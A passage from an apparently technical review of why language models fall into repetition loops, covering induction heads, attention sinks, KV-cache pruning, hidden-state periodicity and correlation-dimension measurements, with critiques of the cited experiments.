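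DITTO cut repeated sentences by about 80%, which is good evidence that self-reinforcement contributes to loops. But the other penalties almost eliminated repeated sentences while leaving self-reinforcement in place. Apparently, a model with strong self-reinforcement can still loop rarely if it rarely writes the first repeat. Self-reinforcement therefore better explains why loops continue than why they start. The continuations tested were also short, and when Xu and colleagues applied DITTO only to sequences of up to 150 tokens, the probability of repetition began to climb again in longer contexts.

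### Induction heads

Xu and colleagues did not establish what inside the model produces the rise. The usual explanation is a component called an induction head. Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If A was followed by B earlier, they predict B when A appears again. Because the tokens are random, their meaning can't help with the prediction.

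Suppose the context is "I love oranges . I love", with the full stop as a token. The prediction takes three steps.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The third position, "oranges", now also contains the information that "love" came before it.
2. At the final "love", the induction head computes a query that matches positions preceded by "love". The best match is the third position.
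3. The head attends to that position, and the value it reads there raises the score of "oranges".

The second step uses the output of the first, so the process needs at least two layers. Consistent with this, induction heads occur in two-layer models but not one-layer models. Once the model has written "oranges", the same steps point to the full stop, then to "I", then to "love" again.

Each further cycle adds one more matching position. To see what this does, suppose an induction head gives each match a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. After the softmax, a match counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as another token. Suppose also that 1,000 tokens come before the loop and that its period is thirty. After n copies, the share of attention on the matches is

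148n / (148n + 29n + 1000).

Finally, suppose that the head multiplies the odds of the repeated token by exp(8 × share). The table shows the result for tokens with starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Earlier copies | Attention on matches | Probability, starting at 0.1 | Probability, starting at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
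| 10 | 53% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 79% | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| Limit | 84% | 0.989 | 0.997 |

The scores and the factor of 8 are invented, but one such head reproduces the main features of the measurements by Xu and colleagues. Probability rises with each copy and levels off below one, and a token that starts with a higher probability rises faster and ends higher. Probability levels off because each new cycle adds 29 tokens that don't match along with the one that does. If all 30 tokens were at their maximum probability, sampling would depart from the repeated wording in 28% of cycles in the first case and 8% in the second.

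Exact matching can't explain semantic loops, in which the words change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads also support looser kinds of pattern completion. But according to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, later work found that other components matter more for some in-context learning tasks. The induction-head account is much stronger for verbatim loops than for semantic ones.

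### Attention during real loops

Duan and colleagues examined attention during loops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They describe a V-shaped pattern, with high attention to the first few tokens and the most recent 128, and low attention in between. The first tokens are attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. As a loop continued, a growing share of attention also went to repeated text further back than the last 128 tokens. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model attends too much to its own repetitions, which makes the same tokens more probable and the loop nearly inescapable. They also report that attention shifts before loops begin, which the section on early signs covers.

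The share of attention on repeated tokens could grow just because there are more of them. Suppose a loop with a thirty-token period starts after 2,000 tokens of ordinary text, and every token receives equal attention. Repeated text older than 128 tokens then gets 7% of the attention after ten cycles and 57% after a hundred, without any preference for repetition. The recent end of the V is no better evidence of such a preference, because attention to recent tokens is also normal in healthy text, and after five cycles the last 128 tokens all belong to the loop. A better test would compare the attention per repeated token with the attention per token at the same distance in text that doesn't loop.

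Even so, the rise in probability that Xu and colleagues found when they added copies must depend on some attention to earlier text, because earlier positions in a Transformer can influence the current one only through attention. In the toy example above, the head never changes, and the whole rise comes from the number of copies. It is not yet known which heads matter or whether a loop would end without them.

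In DITTO, the retrained model received the same kind of repetitive context, but the probability it gave to another repetition fell. More copies may automatically attract more attention, but how that attention affects the next token depends on training.

### Switching heads off

Removing heads tests their role more directly. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ablated (switched off) induction heads at the point where repetitive phrases began. This reduced the number of repetitive outputs, but ablating randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat. Repetition dropped sharply when they ablated the top 3% of induction heads, but rebounded when they removed larger fractions.

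This supports a causal role for induction heads, though not an exclusive one. Given the result for random heads, part of the reduction may come simply from disturbing the model. The rebound may occur because removing many heads damages whatever else keeps text varied, or because other heads take over the copying. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Doan and colleagues conclude that various heads contribute to repetition and that those responsible are difficult to identify. Feed-forward neurons probably contribute too. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers containing neurons linked to repetition with those containing induction heads, and found partial overlap in Gemma-2B but no strong overlap in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

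In the since-withdrawn paper *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that induction heads dominate the output during repetition and shut out the other heads. To score each head, they took its activation from a run with an intact pattern, inserted it into a run with a corrupted pattern, and measured how far the correct token's score recovered. They counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads and called the model "toxic" when these supplied at least 65% of the total effect. Their proof that this dominance persists is informal and assumes that the feedback occurs. Because of these weaknesses and the withdrawal, the paper adds little to the evidence from Doan and colleagues.

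### Taking the copies out of the cache

Another way to test the account is to delete repeated text from the KV cache and leave the heads unchanged, as *LoopGuard* does. *LoopGuard* attributes loops to some heads locking onto a short suffix of the text, after which the cache preserves each new copy for them to attend to again.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens. If the text repeats with period P and the queries and keys nearly recur, the score between positions t and i is nearly the same as between t − P and i − P. *LoopGuard* proves this with an error bound that shrinks as the recurrence becomes more exact. A head that attends mostly to the suffix therefore retrieves nearly the same information at the same point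 in every cycle.

The paper then argues that small disturbances die out, which would make the loop an attractor. It only sketches this step, and the sketch assumes that the model's update shrinks disturbances near the loop, which is most of what it would have to prove.

During generation, *LoopGuard* monitors the last 256 tokens for low word variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it prunes the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the distant text and some recent tokens from outside the repeated blocks, and generation continues from the pruned cache.

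The tests use LoopBench, a benchmark unrelated to the LoopBench of Duan and colleagues. In one half, LoopBench-DC, the model must list names and other entities from long news texts in a strict data format. In the other half, LoopBench-RI, the model is given a long story and must repeatedly draft, correct and expand its own text. All runs used greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens. A run counted as a loop if fewer than about 20% of its tokens were distinct, it compressed to 12% of its original size or less, and it came within 20 tokens of the limit.

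| Task and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | *LoopGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| DC, Llama3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| RI, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| RI, Llama3.2-1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

StreamingLLM and H2O are existing ways to save memory. StreamingLLM keeps the first tokens and a sliding window of recent ones, while H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. Both had the same 1,024-token cache limit as *LoopGuard*, so a smaller cache alone doesn't stop loops. H2O did slightly worse than the full cache on the RI tasks, as one would expect if heads attend to repeats and H2O then keeps those tokens, but the difference is only five or six percentage points.

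The timing of the pruning also mattered. A version that pruned all the time still looped in 79.8% of runs, even though it intervened an average of 12.5 times per run, compared with 4.8 for the full method. Pruning didn't reduce accuracy on a separate set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, where *LoopGuard* scored 53.6 and the full cache scored 50.5.

These results are the best evidence here that copies in the cache sustain a loop once it is running. They are weaker evidence about the heads, because the pruning removes the copies from every head at once. None of the comparisons deletes an equal number of unrepeated tokens at the same moment, so it is unclear whether removing the repeats matters or whether any large cut would work. The success rate may also be somewhat inflated, because *LoopGuard* triggers its pruning with the same thresholds for variety and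 compressibility that the benchmark uses to define a loop, so a run that turned into a semantic loop could count as a success. However, average length fell from around 2,500 tokens to about 1,400, which suggests that many runs ended on their own.

Most runs needed three to five interventions. Removing the copies evidently stopped the repetition, but the model often started repeating again. An attractor would produce this kind of return after a disturbance, though the same prompt could also have caused a new loop.

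### Models told to repeat one word

Models told to repeat a single word often break off after a while and write something unrelated. Self-reinforcement suggests that they should continue indefinitely, since no loop is simpler or gathers copies faster. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the attention sink on the first token.

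In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that output by adding very large values to the token's hidden state, and later layers then attend to it heavily. A long run of one word triggers the same neurons. Attention takes a weighted average of values, and averaging identical values leaves them unchanged, so the first layer's attention gives the same output for a thousand copies of "poem" as for a single "poem" at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the hidden state at the last copy converges to that of the word on its own.

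The repeated word became an attention sink after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3 (the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters). Setting the responsible neurons to zero reduced the abnormally large hidden states. In a separate test, Yona and colleagues held one such neuron at its normal value for every token after the first, and a model that had previously stopped repeating "company" then kept repeating it. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. The explanation is incomplete, because some words, including "dust" and "bit", never became sinks in LLaMA-2.

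Wang, Yin and colleagues found the opposite when they asked instruction-tuned models to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models mostly produced too many copies, sometimes continuing until they reached the length limit. The two findings are compatible if reinforcement has the stronger effect over the first few hundred copies and the sink has the stronger effect later. In that case, the chance of leaving a loop could fall for hundreds of cycles and then rise. Xu and colleagues' curves stop at 100 copies, so they would not show the rise.

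The case also shows that convergence of the hidden state doesn't guarantee that the text keeps repeating, although the attractor account joins the two. The hidden state of a repeated word does converge to a limit, as the theorem implies, but at that limit the model responds as if a new text were starting, and the loop breaks. The sink probably doesn't break longer loops, since a thirty-token cycle always contains other tokens for the first layer to attend to.

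A model that stops repeating one word can still fall into another loop. In one LLaMA-1 run that Yona and colleagues show, the model moved from "poem" to "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes", and then kept repeating "rhyming". In another, it went from repeating "poem" to writing a few sentences about the United States in the nineteenth century, and then began repeating two of those sentences.

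## Whether hidden states return to the same path each cycle

If a loop is a cycle in hidden-state space, the hidden state should return to nearly the same place each time the model reaches the same token of the repeated sentence. For a loop with a period of P tokens, the path is near-periodic if the states at positions t and t + P are close for every token in the cycle. The two states need not be identical, because the KV cache has grown by P tokens in between.

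### Measuring the return

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 although they are 5 apart, so a measurement of near-periodicity should also report the distance.

Similarity also needs a baseline, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions regardless of the text. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) scaled GPT-2's hidden states to unit length and averaged them over the positions of a prompt. The average had a length of 0.76 to 0.87 throughout the network, which implies a typical cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.75 between any two positions. A similarity of 0.7 between two passes through a loop would therefore fall within the baseline range.

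A good way to check whether hidden states retrace the same path is to compare two passes, then shift one by a single token and compare them again. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) does this for recurrent networks, an older design that overwrites a fixed-size state at every step. The networks had to write out a stored sequence a requested number of times. The analysis subtracts each copy's average state, leaving only the movement within the copy. Successive copies then had a mean cosine similarity of 0.939, which fell to −0.138 when one copy was shifted by one position. The averages changed from copy to copy, and a linear readout could recover the amount of output remaining from the states, with an R² between 0.73 and 0.98. A near-periodic path therefore doesn't mean that a network is stuck, since these networks followed almost the same path in each copy while their states still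 tracked progress.

A recurrence plot compares all pairs of states at once. It has a mark in row i and column j if states i and j are closer than some threshold. For three copies of "we are lost .", which has a period of four, an ideal plot looks like this:

```
      w a l . w a l . w a l .
  w   x - - - x - - - x - - -
  a   - x - - - x - - - x - -
  l   - - x - - - x - - - x -
  .   - - - x - - - x - - - x
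  w   x - - - x - - - x - - -
  a   - x - - - x - - - x - -
  l   - - x - - - x - - - x -
  .   - - - x - - - x - - - x
  w   x - - - x - - - x - - -
  a   - x - - - x - - - x - -
  l   - - x - - - x - - - x -
  .   - - - x - - - x - - - x
```

The long diagonal of the recurrence plot compares each state with itself. The parallel lines four and eight places away show the loop, with states resembling those four and eight places earlier. A chance resemblance between two states would leave an isolated mark, so a common summary of the plot is determinism, the fraction of marks that lie on diagonal lines.

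*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) builds such plots from next-token log-probabilities and suggests that if two states are close, the text between them could be removed with little effect on what follows. The text in one cycle of a loop fits this description reasonably well.

Farid sets the threshold so that 5% of all pairs of states are marked. This makes plots comparable, but it also means that 5% of pairs are marked even when the states are random. In a perfect loop of period P, about 1/P of the pairs are a whole number of periods apart. That is 5.3% for a period of 19, close to the 5% marked, but only 2% for a period of 50, so more than half of the marks would then have to come from other pairs.

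Farid applied the method to the final hidden states of GPT-2. Median determinism over ten prompts was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. The median at 0.3 is well below 1, but not every run at that temperature loops. In a separate set of samples at 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop.

### Similarity in successive cycles

Duan and colleagues studied statement loops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They took a token that recurs in every cycle, such as the "But" that opens a repeated paragraph, and compared its hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output at each layer with those from the previous cycle. As the loop went on, the cosine similarity between cycles rose to nearly 1 and the distance fell to nearly 0. In normal reasoning, the vectors kept changing. Two loops in Qwen3-8B showed much the same pattern.

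Duan and colleagues call this a state collapse and conclude that a loop is a distinct internal state. (They also grouped whole sentences into clusters and followed the order in which the model visited them, which the section on early signs covers.)

To measure how distinct the looping state is, they trained classifiers to tell looping from normal text using hidden states alone. The classifiers received the average state over a sentence for statement loops and the state at a single token for numerical loops. They tested a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a small neural network on two models, and accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% in every case. The linear classifier did as well as the others, so a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is enough to tell looping from normal text.

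The classifier's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. A statement loop repeats the same few sentences, so if copies of one sentence appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can succeed by memorizing them. Hidden states also encode what the text is about, and a page of recurring digits or failed retries differs from ordinary reasoning in content as well as in repetition. Once a verbatim loop is under way, counting repeated n-grams would probably distinguish it from ordinary reasoning about as well. The accuracy shows that hidden states contain information about whether the text is looping, which is expected because the model computes them from that text.

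### What periodic text forces

The same point is the main objection to reading the similarity measurements as evidence for an attractor. For a given model, the tokens completely determine the hidden states, so periodic text may produce near-periodic states whatever kind of system the model is.

Take again an attention layer that gives equal weight to every token, now with 1,000 tokens of ordinary text before a loop with a period of 20. Let a be the average value vector of the earlier text and b the average over one cycle of the loop. After n cycles the layer's output is

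w·a + (1 − w)·b, with w = 1000 / (1000 + 20n).

As n grows, w goes to zero and the output approaches b. The table gives the remaining distance to b and the change over the next cycle, both as a percentage of the distance between a and b.

| Cycles completed | Distance left to the limit | Change over the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 83% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 450 | 10% | 0.02% |

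The hidden states in successive cycles must therefore converge. The next layer averages these converging vectors, so the average converges too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it would also apply to a network with random weights reading any sentence repeated often enough.

The table also shows that comparing each cycle with the one before makes a loop look more settled than it is. After 50 cycles, the output changes by only 0.5% per cycle, but it is still halfway to its limit and would move another 17% between cycles 50 and 100. Duan and colleagues compared neighbouring cycles, so their near-zero distances don't establish that the states have stopped drifting. Comparing cycles that are far apart would be a better test.

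Real attention heads don't weight all tokens equally, and the way a model encodes position also matters. With rotary embeddings, attention depends on position only through the distance between tokens, and the same word enters the first layer as the same vector in every cycle. Heads that favour recent tokens then converge faster than in the table. If every head attends only to the last 128 tokens, the first layer's window contains only the loop after seven cycles, and its outputs repeat exactly. Each further layer reaches back another 127 tokens, so in a model with 32 such layers, every hidden state would repeat exactly after about 4,000 tokens of looping, purely because the text does.

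GPT-2 adds a different position vector to the token embedding at each position, so its inputs never repeat exactly, even when the text does. How closely the hidden states return to the same path each cycle depends on how much this difference affects the later layers.

Attention sinks don't prevent convergence either. Suppose the first token attracts as much attention as 1,000 ordinary ones. The loop then needs 100 cycles instead of 50 to receive half of the attention weight. But the sink contributes the same value vector every time, so a strong sink can make neighbouring cycles very similar early in a loop, when the output is still far from its limit.

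A model in a loop does pass through nearly the same states each time, as the measurements show, and those states do lead it to choose the same tokens again. But the argument also applies where periodic text makes another copy less likely, as in the model that Xu and colleagues retrained with DITTO, or where the repetition breaks off, as in the single-word runs that Yona and colleagues studied. So near-periodic states, though expected in a verbatim loop, don't explain why it continues.

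Near-periodic hidden states would be much more informative if they appeared while the text was not periodic, as in a semantic loop or just before a verbatim one. But in those cases the same token doesn't recur at a fixed distance, so researchers can't compare states token by token as Duan and colleagues did.

### Repetition without a runaway loop

One possible control is to feed the text of a loop into the model as a prompt instead of having the model generate it. This is uninformative if the model and the full text are the same, because Pakniyat's result on the KV cache implies that processing a text gives the same states as generating it, apart from rounding errors. The model has no separate record of which tokens it generated.

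A more useful test would give the model repeated text that it wouldn't have generated itself, such as the random strings that Xu and colleagues copied 100 times. If hidden states converge from cycle to cycle as quickly for random strings as for natural loops, the similarity between cycles comes from repetition itself. If they converge faster for natural loops, repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, but an attractor might. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

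*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question. It uses Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and two sets of prompts. After "natural" prompts, greedy decoding falls into a cycle on its own. The other prompts already contain repetition, which the model continues. The paper argues that distinct mechanisms sustain the two kinds of repetition. If so, equally periodic texts can involve different internal processes, and a measure of similarity between cycles might miss the difference. But the paper compares mechanisms and doesn't establish whether one kind of loop returns more closely to its earlier states.

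A second control is repetition that is correct or useful, and there is at least some evidence that similar patterns occur there. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trains small Transformers on tasks with repetitive answers. In one task, the model must write a given number eight times and then the next number eight times. The cosine similarities between hidden states formed blocks that matched the blocks of repeated numbers, so high similarity also appeared when repetition was correct. The recurrent networks in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* are another case.

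These studies are enough to show that near-periodic states are not by themselves a sign of failure, but they don't compare useful repetition with a runaway loop of the same period and length in the same model. A researcher could easily do this by asking a model to write a sentence forty times, finding a run in which it loops on a similar sentence forty times, and comparing the distances between cycles in the two runs. Nobody seems to have published this comparison either.

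### Disturbing a running loop

Disturbing the loop avoids the objection, because periodic text doesn't determine what happens after the period is broken. If the loop is an attractor, the model should return to it.

The smallest disturbance is noise added to the vectors. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the prompt embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared each run with its neighbours under greedy decoding. At first the runs usually produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could even shrink. Eventually one run produced a different token, and the distance jumped.

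These texts were ordinary reasoning, not loops. Hidden states can therefore converge after slight noise even in healthy text, as long as the tokens match, so this recovery is not evidence of a loop attractor. Testing whether a loop is an attractor requires noise large enough to change a token.

Random sampling changes tokens by itself, and Farid used it to measure how hard a loop is to leave. The measure is the gap Δ between the repeated token's score before the softmax and that of the highest-scoring alternative. At temperature T, the alternative is exp(−Δ/T) times as probable as the repeated token. Farid let GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 runs ended in a loop, with a median period of 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

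The table gives GPT-2's median gap at the weakest point of the cycle and the rival token's chance of being sampled there if no other token competes.

| Cycle | Smallest gap | Rival's chance at T = 1 | Rival's chance at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 41% | 33% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 2.6% | 0.07% |

This is direct evidence, at least in small models, that the chance of leaving a loop falls steeply over the first few cycles and then levels off, because the gaps stop growing. The chance stays above zero, so these loops are metastable. The median chance of staying in a GPT-2 loop until the 320-token limit was 89% at a temperature of 0.31, about 50% at 0.53 and 6% at 0.75. In one run at 0.55, GPT-2 entered two loops, spent more than a hundred tokens in each and left both.

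The gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops. The averaging argument doesn't predict this increase, because periodic text makes the hidden states converge but doesn't determine whether the repeated token gains or loses probability along the way.

However, Farid's survival figures count any departure from the exact wording as an escape, even if the run returns to the old sentence. As a rough check, 27% of freely sampled 200-token runs from GPT-2 ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.5, at most 6% at 0.7, and none at 0.9 or above. So at high temperatures the model rarely stays in loops or falls back into them, but these samples don't show whether a run that ended in a loop had returned to an old one or entered a new one.

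Duan and colleagues tried a much larger disturbance. They inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" into 50 numerical loops and 50 statement loops per model, after 20 repetitions of a numerical block or 3 of a sentence. Given up to 4,000 further tokens, the models reached the marker that ends their reasoning in 58% to 80% of the numerical loops, depending on the model. For statement loops, the rate was 80% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1 and 70% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version.

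These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of loops as nearly inescapable, since inserting a single sentence was usually enough to end them. But they are a weak test for an attractor, because the inserted sentence tells the model to stop as well as disturbing the loop. Inserting a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction. In the 20% to 42% of numerical loops where the model didn't finish, it may have gone back to the same digits, started a different loop or kept reasoning, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

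The rates are also noisy. With 50 loops, each rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. For three models, the completion rate falls at some point as the token limit rises, which couldn't happen if the same runs had continued longer.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate brief effects from lasting ones, and it studies repeated calls to a model. Kaplanski ran 30-step loops in which GPT-4o-mini kept extending a transcript of its own output, and at a chosen step added between 5 and 400 tokens of text written to fit the conversation. He then clustered the text from each step by meaning and compared the run with a matched run that had no added text.

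With 400 added tokens, about 67% of runs finished in a different cluster from their twins, but random sampling alone led two undisturbed runs from the same prompt to finish in different clusters about 35% of the time. By a stricter measure, only about 36% of runs left their original cluster as soon as the text was added and were still outside it at the end.

In those runs, the model's context held only the last 12,000 characters, so the added text had often dropped out before the end. Lasting escape was much more common when the model kept the full transcript, reaching 50% at around 400 tokens and 75–80% by 1,500. This version is closer to a single generation, where an inserted token stays in the KV cache. At high doses, adding the same passage repeatedly produced lasting escape in 54–58% of runs, compared with 74–79% for varied passages.

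Kaplanski's loops are settled patterns across many calls and may not repeat anything word for word. The measurements also use the meaning of the text, not hidden states, but the methods would carry over to a repetition loop. An experimenter could insert a neutral phrase into a running loop, continue with plain sampling, and check over the next ten or twenty cycles whether the old sentence resumes and whether the hidden states return to their earlier path. Running the same loop without the phrase would show how often it ends by chance. Inserting the phrase into a requested repetition would show whether runaway loops resume more readily than requested ones.

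No published study appears to have tested whether hidden states return to the same path each cycle within a single generation. Farid's survey of about 200 papers lists the basin of attraction of a repetition loop as a conjecture, with no measurement to support it.

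## Collapse into fewer dimensions

A path can collapse into fewer dimensions without repeating, as when someone wanders at random along a corridor. It can also repeat without collapsing, like the route of a postman who visits the same 200 houses all over town in the same order every day. A semantic loop that keeps returning to "Being-with" in new sentences may resemble the wanderer's path. A model that repeats a long failed argument word for word is more like the postman, since it passes through hundreds of distinct states in each cycle.

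Researchers also use "collapse" in other senses. Duan and colleagues apply it to the growing similarity between successive cycles. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) use it for a loss of variety across separate outputs, as when a model tells every user the same joke, and trace this loss to the objective used in reinforcement learning. Du and Tanaka-Ishii use "mode collapse" for a loss of variety within one generation, the sense relevant to loops.

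They argue that a model gets stuck because its internal path ends up in a low-dimensional metastable region that is hard to leave. They avoid calling this region an attractor because they think attractors are generally neither well defined nor directly observable in systems like language models.

### Correlation dimension

To measure collapse, Du and Tanaka-Ishii use the correlation dimension, which Grassberger and Procaccia introduced in 1983 to study chaotic systems. It starts from the correlation sum, the share of all pairs of states that are closer together than some distance ε. For a path of t states,

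C(ε) = (number of pairs closer than ε) / (t(t − 1)/2).

If the states are spread evenly along a line, doubling ε doubles each state's number of neighbours, so C doubles. On a flat surface C quadruples, and in a solid it grows eightfold. In general C grows in proportion to ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. Strictly, d is defined for an infinitely long path as ε approaches zero. In practice, researchers plot log C against log ε and estimate d from the slope over some range of distances.

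In a verbatim loop with a period of 20 whose states recur exactly, the share of pairs that coincide after n cycles is (n − 1)/(20n − 1). This is 4.5% after 10 cycles and 4.95% after 100, and it approaches 1/20. If ε is smaller than the gap between any two distinct states, C, the share of pairs within ε of each other, does not depend on ε. The slope of log C against log ε is therefore zero, and so is the dimension. A continuous cycle, such as a point moving smoothly around a circle, has a dimension of 1 because each state has others arbitrarily close to it.

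The measured dimension depends heavily on the range of distances used. Suppose the 20 states are evenly spaced around a circle. About 15% of pairs are then within one and a half steps of each other, and 45% are within four and a half. Tripling the distance triples the share, so the same loop has a dimension of 1 at this larger scale. If the 20 states were instead all equally far apart, C would stay at 5% up to that distance and then jump to 100%. A range that included the jump could give the loop a very high dimension.

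*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Du and Tanaka-Ishii, reports that with well-trained models, the dimension was about 6.5 for articles from a philosophy encyclopedia, about 5 for program code and more than 10 for randomly shuffled text. Openly repetitive text averaged 1.83. The dimension probably didn't reach zero because next-token probabilities differ between early and later copies of a sentence, and because some distinct states are close enough to count as neighbours.

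A low dimension doesn't always indicate a loop. The researchers had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately bad answers to twenty general questions. The average dimension was 5.04 for normal answers, 4.51 for bland ones, 3.96 for incoherent ones and 3.80 for repetitive ones. Incoherent and repetitive answers are therefore hard to tell apart by dimension, although perplexity separates them easily (13.24 for incoherent answers and 1.25 for repetitive ones). Dimension has the advantage of depending less on surface form than counts of repeated words do. When the researchers rewrote ten Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script, the dimension changed by 5.7% on average and the share of repeated word pairs by 29.8%.

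### A toy system that traps itself

Du and Tanaka-Ishii illustrate collapse with a point that jumps around a plane. At each step the system shrinks the point's coordinates to 0.6 of their size, rotates them by 60 degrees, and shifts the point two units to the left or right. The choice between left and right is random but depends on the past. If m is the average of all the point's horizontal positions so far, the probability of a shift to the right is

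1 / (1 + exp(−2m/β)),

where β acts as a temperature. A point that has spent more time on the right is more likely to go right again, which raises m further. With m = 1, the probability of going right is 73% at β = 2, 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.5. In the paper's simulations, the point visited both sides at the two higher temperatures and stayed on one side at the lowest.

In simpler systems of this kind, the dimension falls as the choice of shift becomes less random, because the point spends most of its time in fewer places. The paper quotes a formula for the case where the probabilities are fixed and every step shrinks distances by the same factor r. The dimension is then the entropy of the choice divided by −log r, capped at the dimension of the space. With r = 0.6, two equally likely shifts give a dimension of 1.36, but if one shift has a 98% chance, the dimension is 0.19.

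When Du and Tanaka-Ishii reduced m by 0.01% at every step, the point visited both sides again, even at the low temperature. Such a small correction can work because an average over a long past changes slowly. After 10,000 steps, one new position moves the average by only about 0.01% of the distance between them, so the correction cancels new bias as fast as it accumulates.

The toy system collapses without cycling, because its path stays random on whichever side it occupies. A small early bias can grow in it, as in self-reinforcement. But Du and Tanaka-Ishii say they don't derive the system from a Transformer, and they assume the shrinking that confines the point. The system therefore shows that feedback from the past can cause collapse, but it doesn't show that this happens in language models.

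### The dimension during generation

For the experiments on a real model, Qwen3-4B-Base continued the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on Heidegger. The researchers used the next-token log-probabilities as the state, summed them within 10,000 groups to save computation, and updated the dimension as the text grew. They fitted the slope between distances of 500 and 1,200. The earlier paper used a range of roughly 100 to 500, which turned out to be too sensitive to small changes in the text, so the dimensions in the two papers aren't comparable.

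The dimension fell as generation went on, and it fell further at lower temperatures. Exact loops also became more common as the temperature dropped, in line with the transition Nakaishi and colleagues reported.

A verbatim loop produces such a fall almost automatically. Suppose a path consists of 1,000 states from ordinary text with a dimension of 8, followed by an exact loop with a period of 20. Suppose also that 1% of the pairs that don't coincide are within 1,200 of each other. The coinciding pairs soon dominate the count at short distances. The slope between distances of 500 and 1,200 drops from 8 to 6.1 after two cycles, 3.9 after five and 2.5 after ten, when the loop makes up only a sixth of the text. Like the similarity between cycles, the low dimension of a verbatim loop mostly reflects the repetition of the text.

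The fall in dimension is more informative when the text doesn't repeat exactly. In a second experiment, Du and Tanaka-Ishii adjusted the temperature at every step to hold the entropy of the next token constant, and the dimension still fell. With entropy fixed at 2.0 nats, exact loops were rarer, but the text often repeated a sentence frame or kept returning to the same ideas. According to the paper, this result is evidence against the view that collapse consists of entropy gradually falling to zero.

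That conclusion seems right, at least for semantic loops. All the experiments limited the choice to the top 50 tokens and then applied top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which can make a verbatim loop permanent at a fixed temperature. Fixing the entropy at a high enough value prevents this. At 1.0 nat over 50 candidates, the most likely token has a probability of at most about 0.85, or 0.95 after top-p filtering. A verbatim loop with a period of 20 would then continue through each cycle no more than a third of the time. If the entropy stayed at 1.0 throughout, most collapsed runs at that setting must have taken looser forms than verbatim loops.

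Even then, the cause of the decline is uncertain. Text that keeps returning to a few ideas leads to a narrow set of predictions for the next word, whether or not an internal trap produced it. Human writing can also become more uniform as an article settles into its subject. Measuring the next few thousand tokens of the real Heidegger article over the same range of distances would show how much of the decline is normal.

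### Persistent directions in the value cache

In the toy system, the average position maintains the bias. Du and Tanaka-Ishii looked for something similar in the value vectors of the KV cache. For each attention head, they searched for directions along which the values change slowly from one token to the next.

Let vₜ be the value vector at position t, minus the average, and let u be a direction. The number vₜ·u says how far the vector extends along u. Du and Tanaka-Ishii solve the generalized eigenvalue problem

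Σ_Δ u = λ Σ u,

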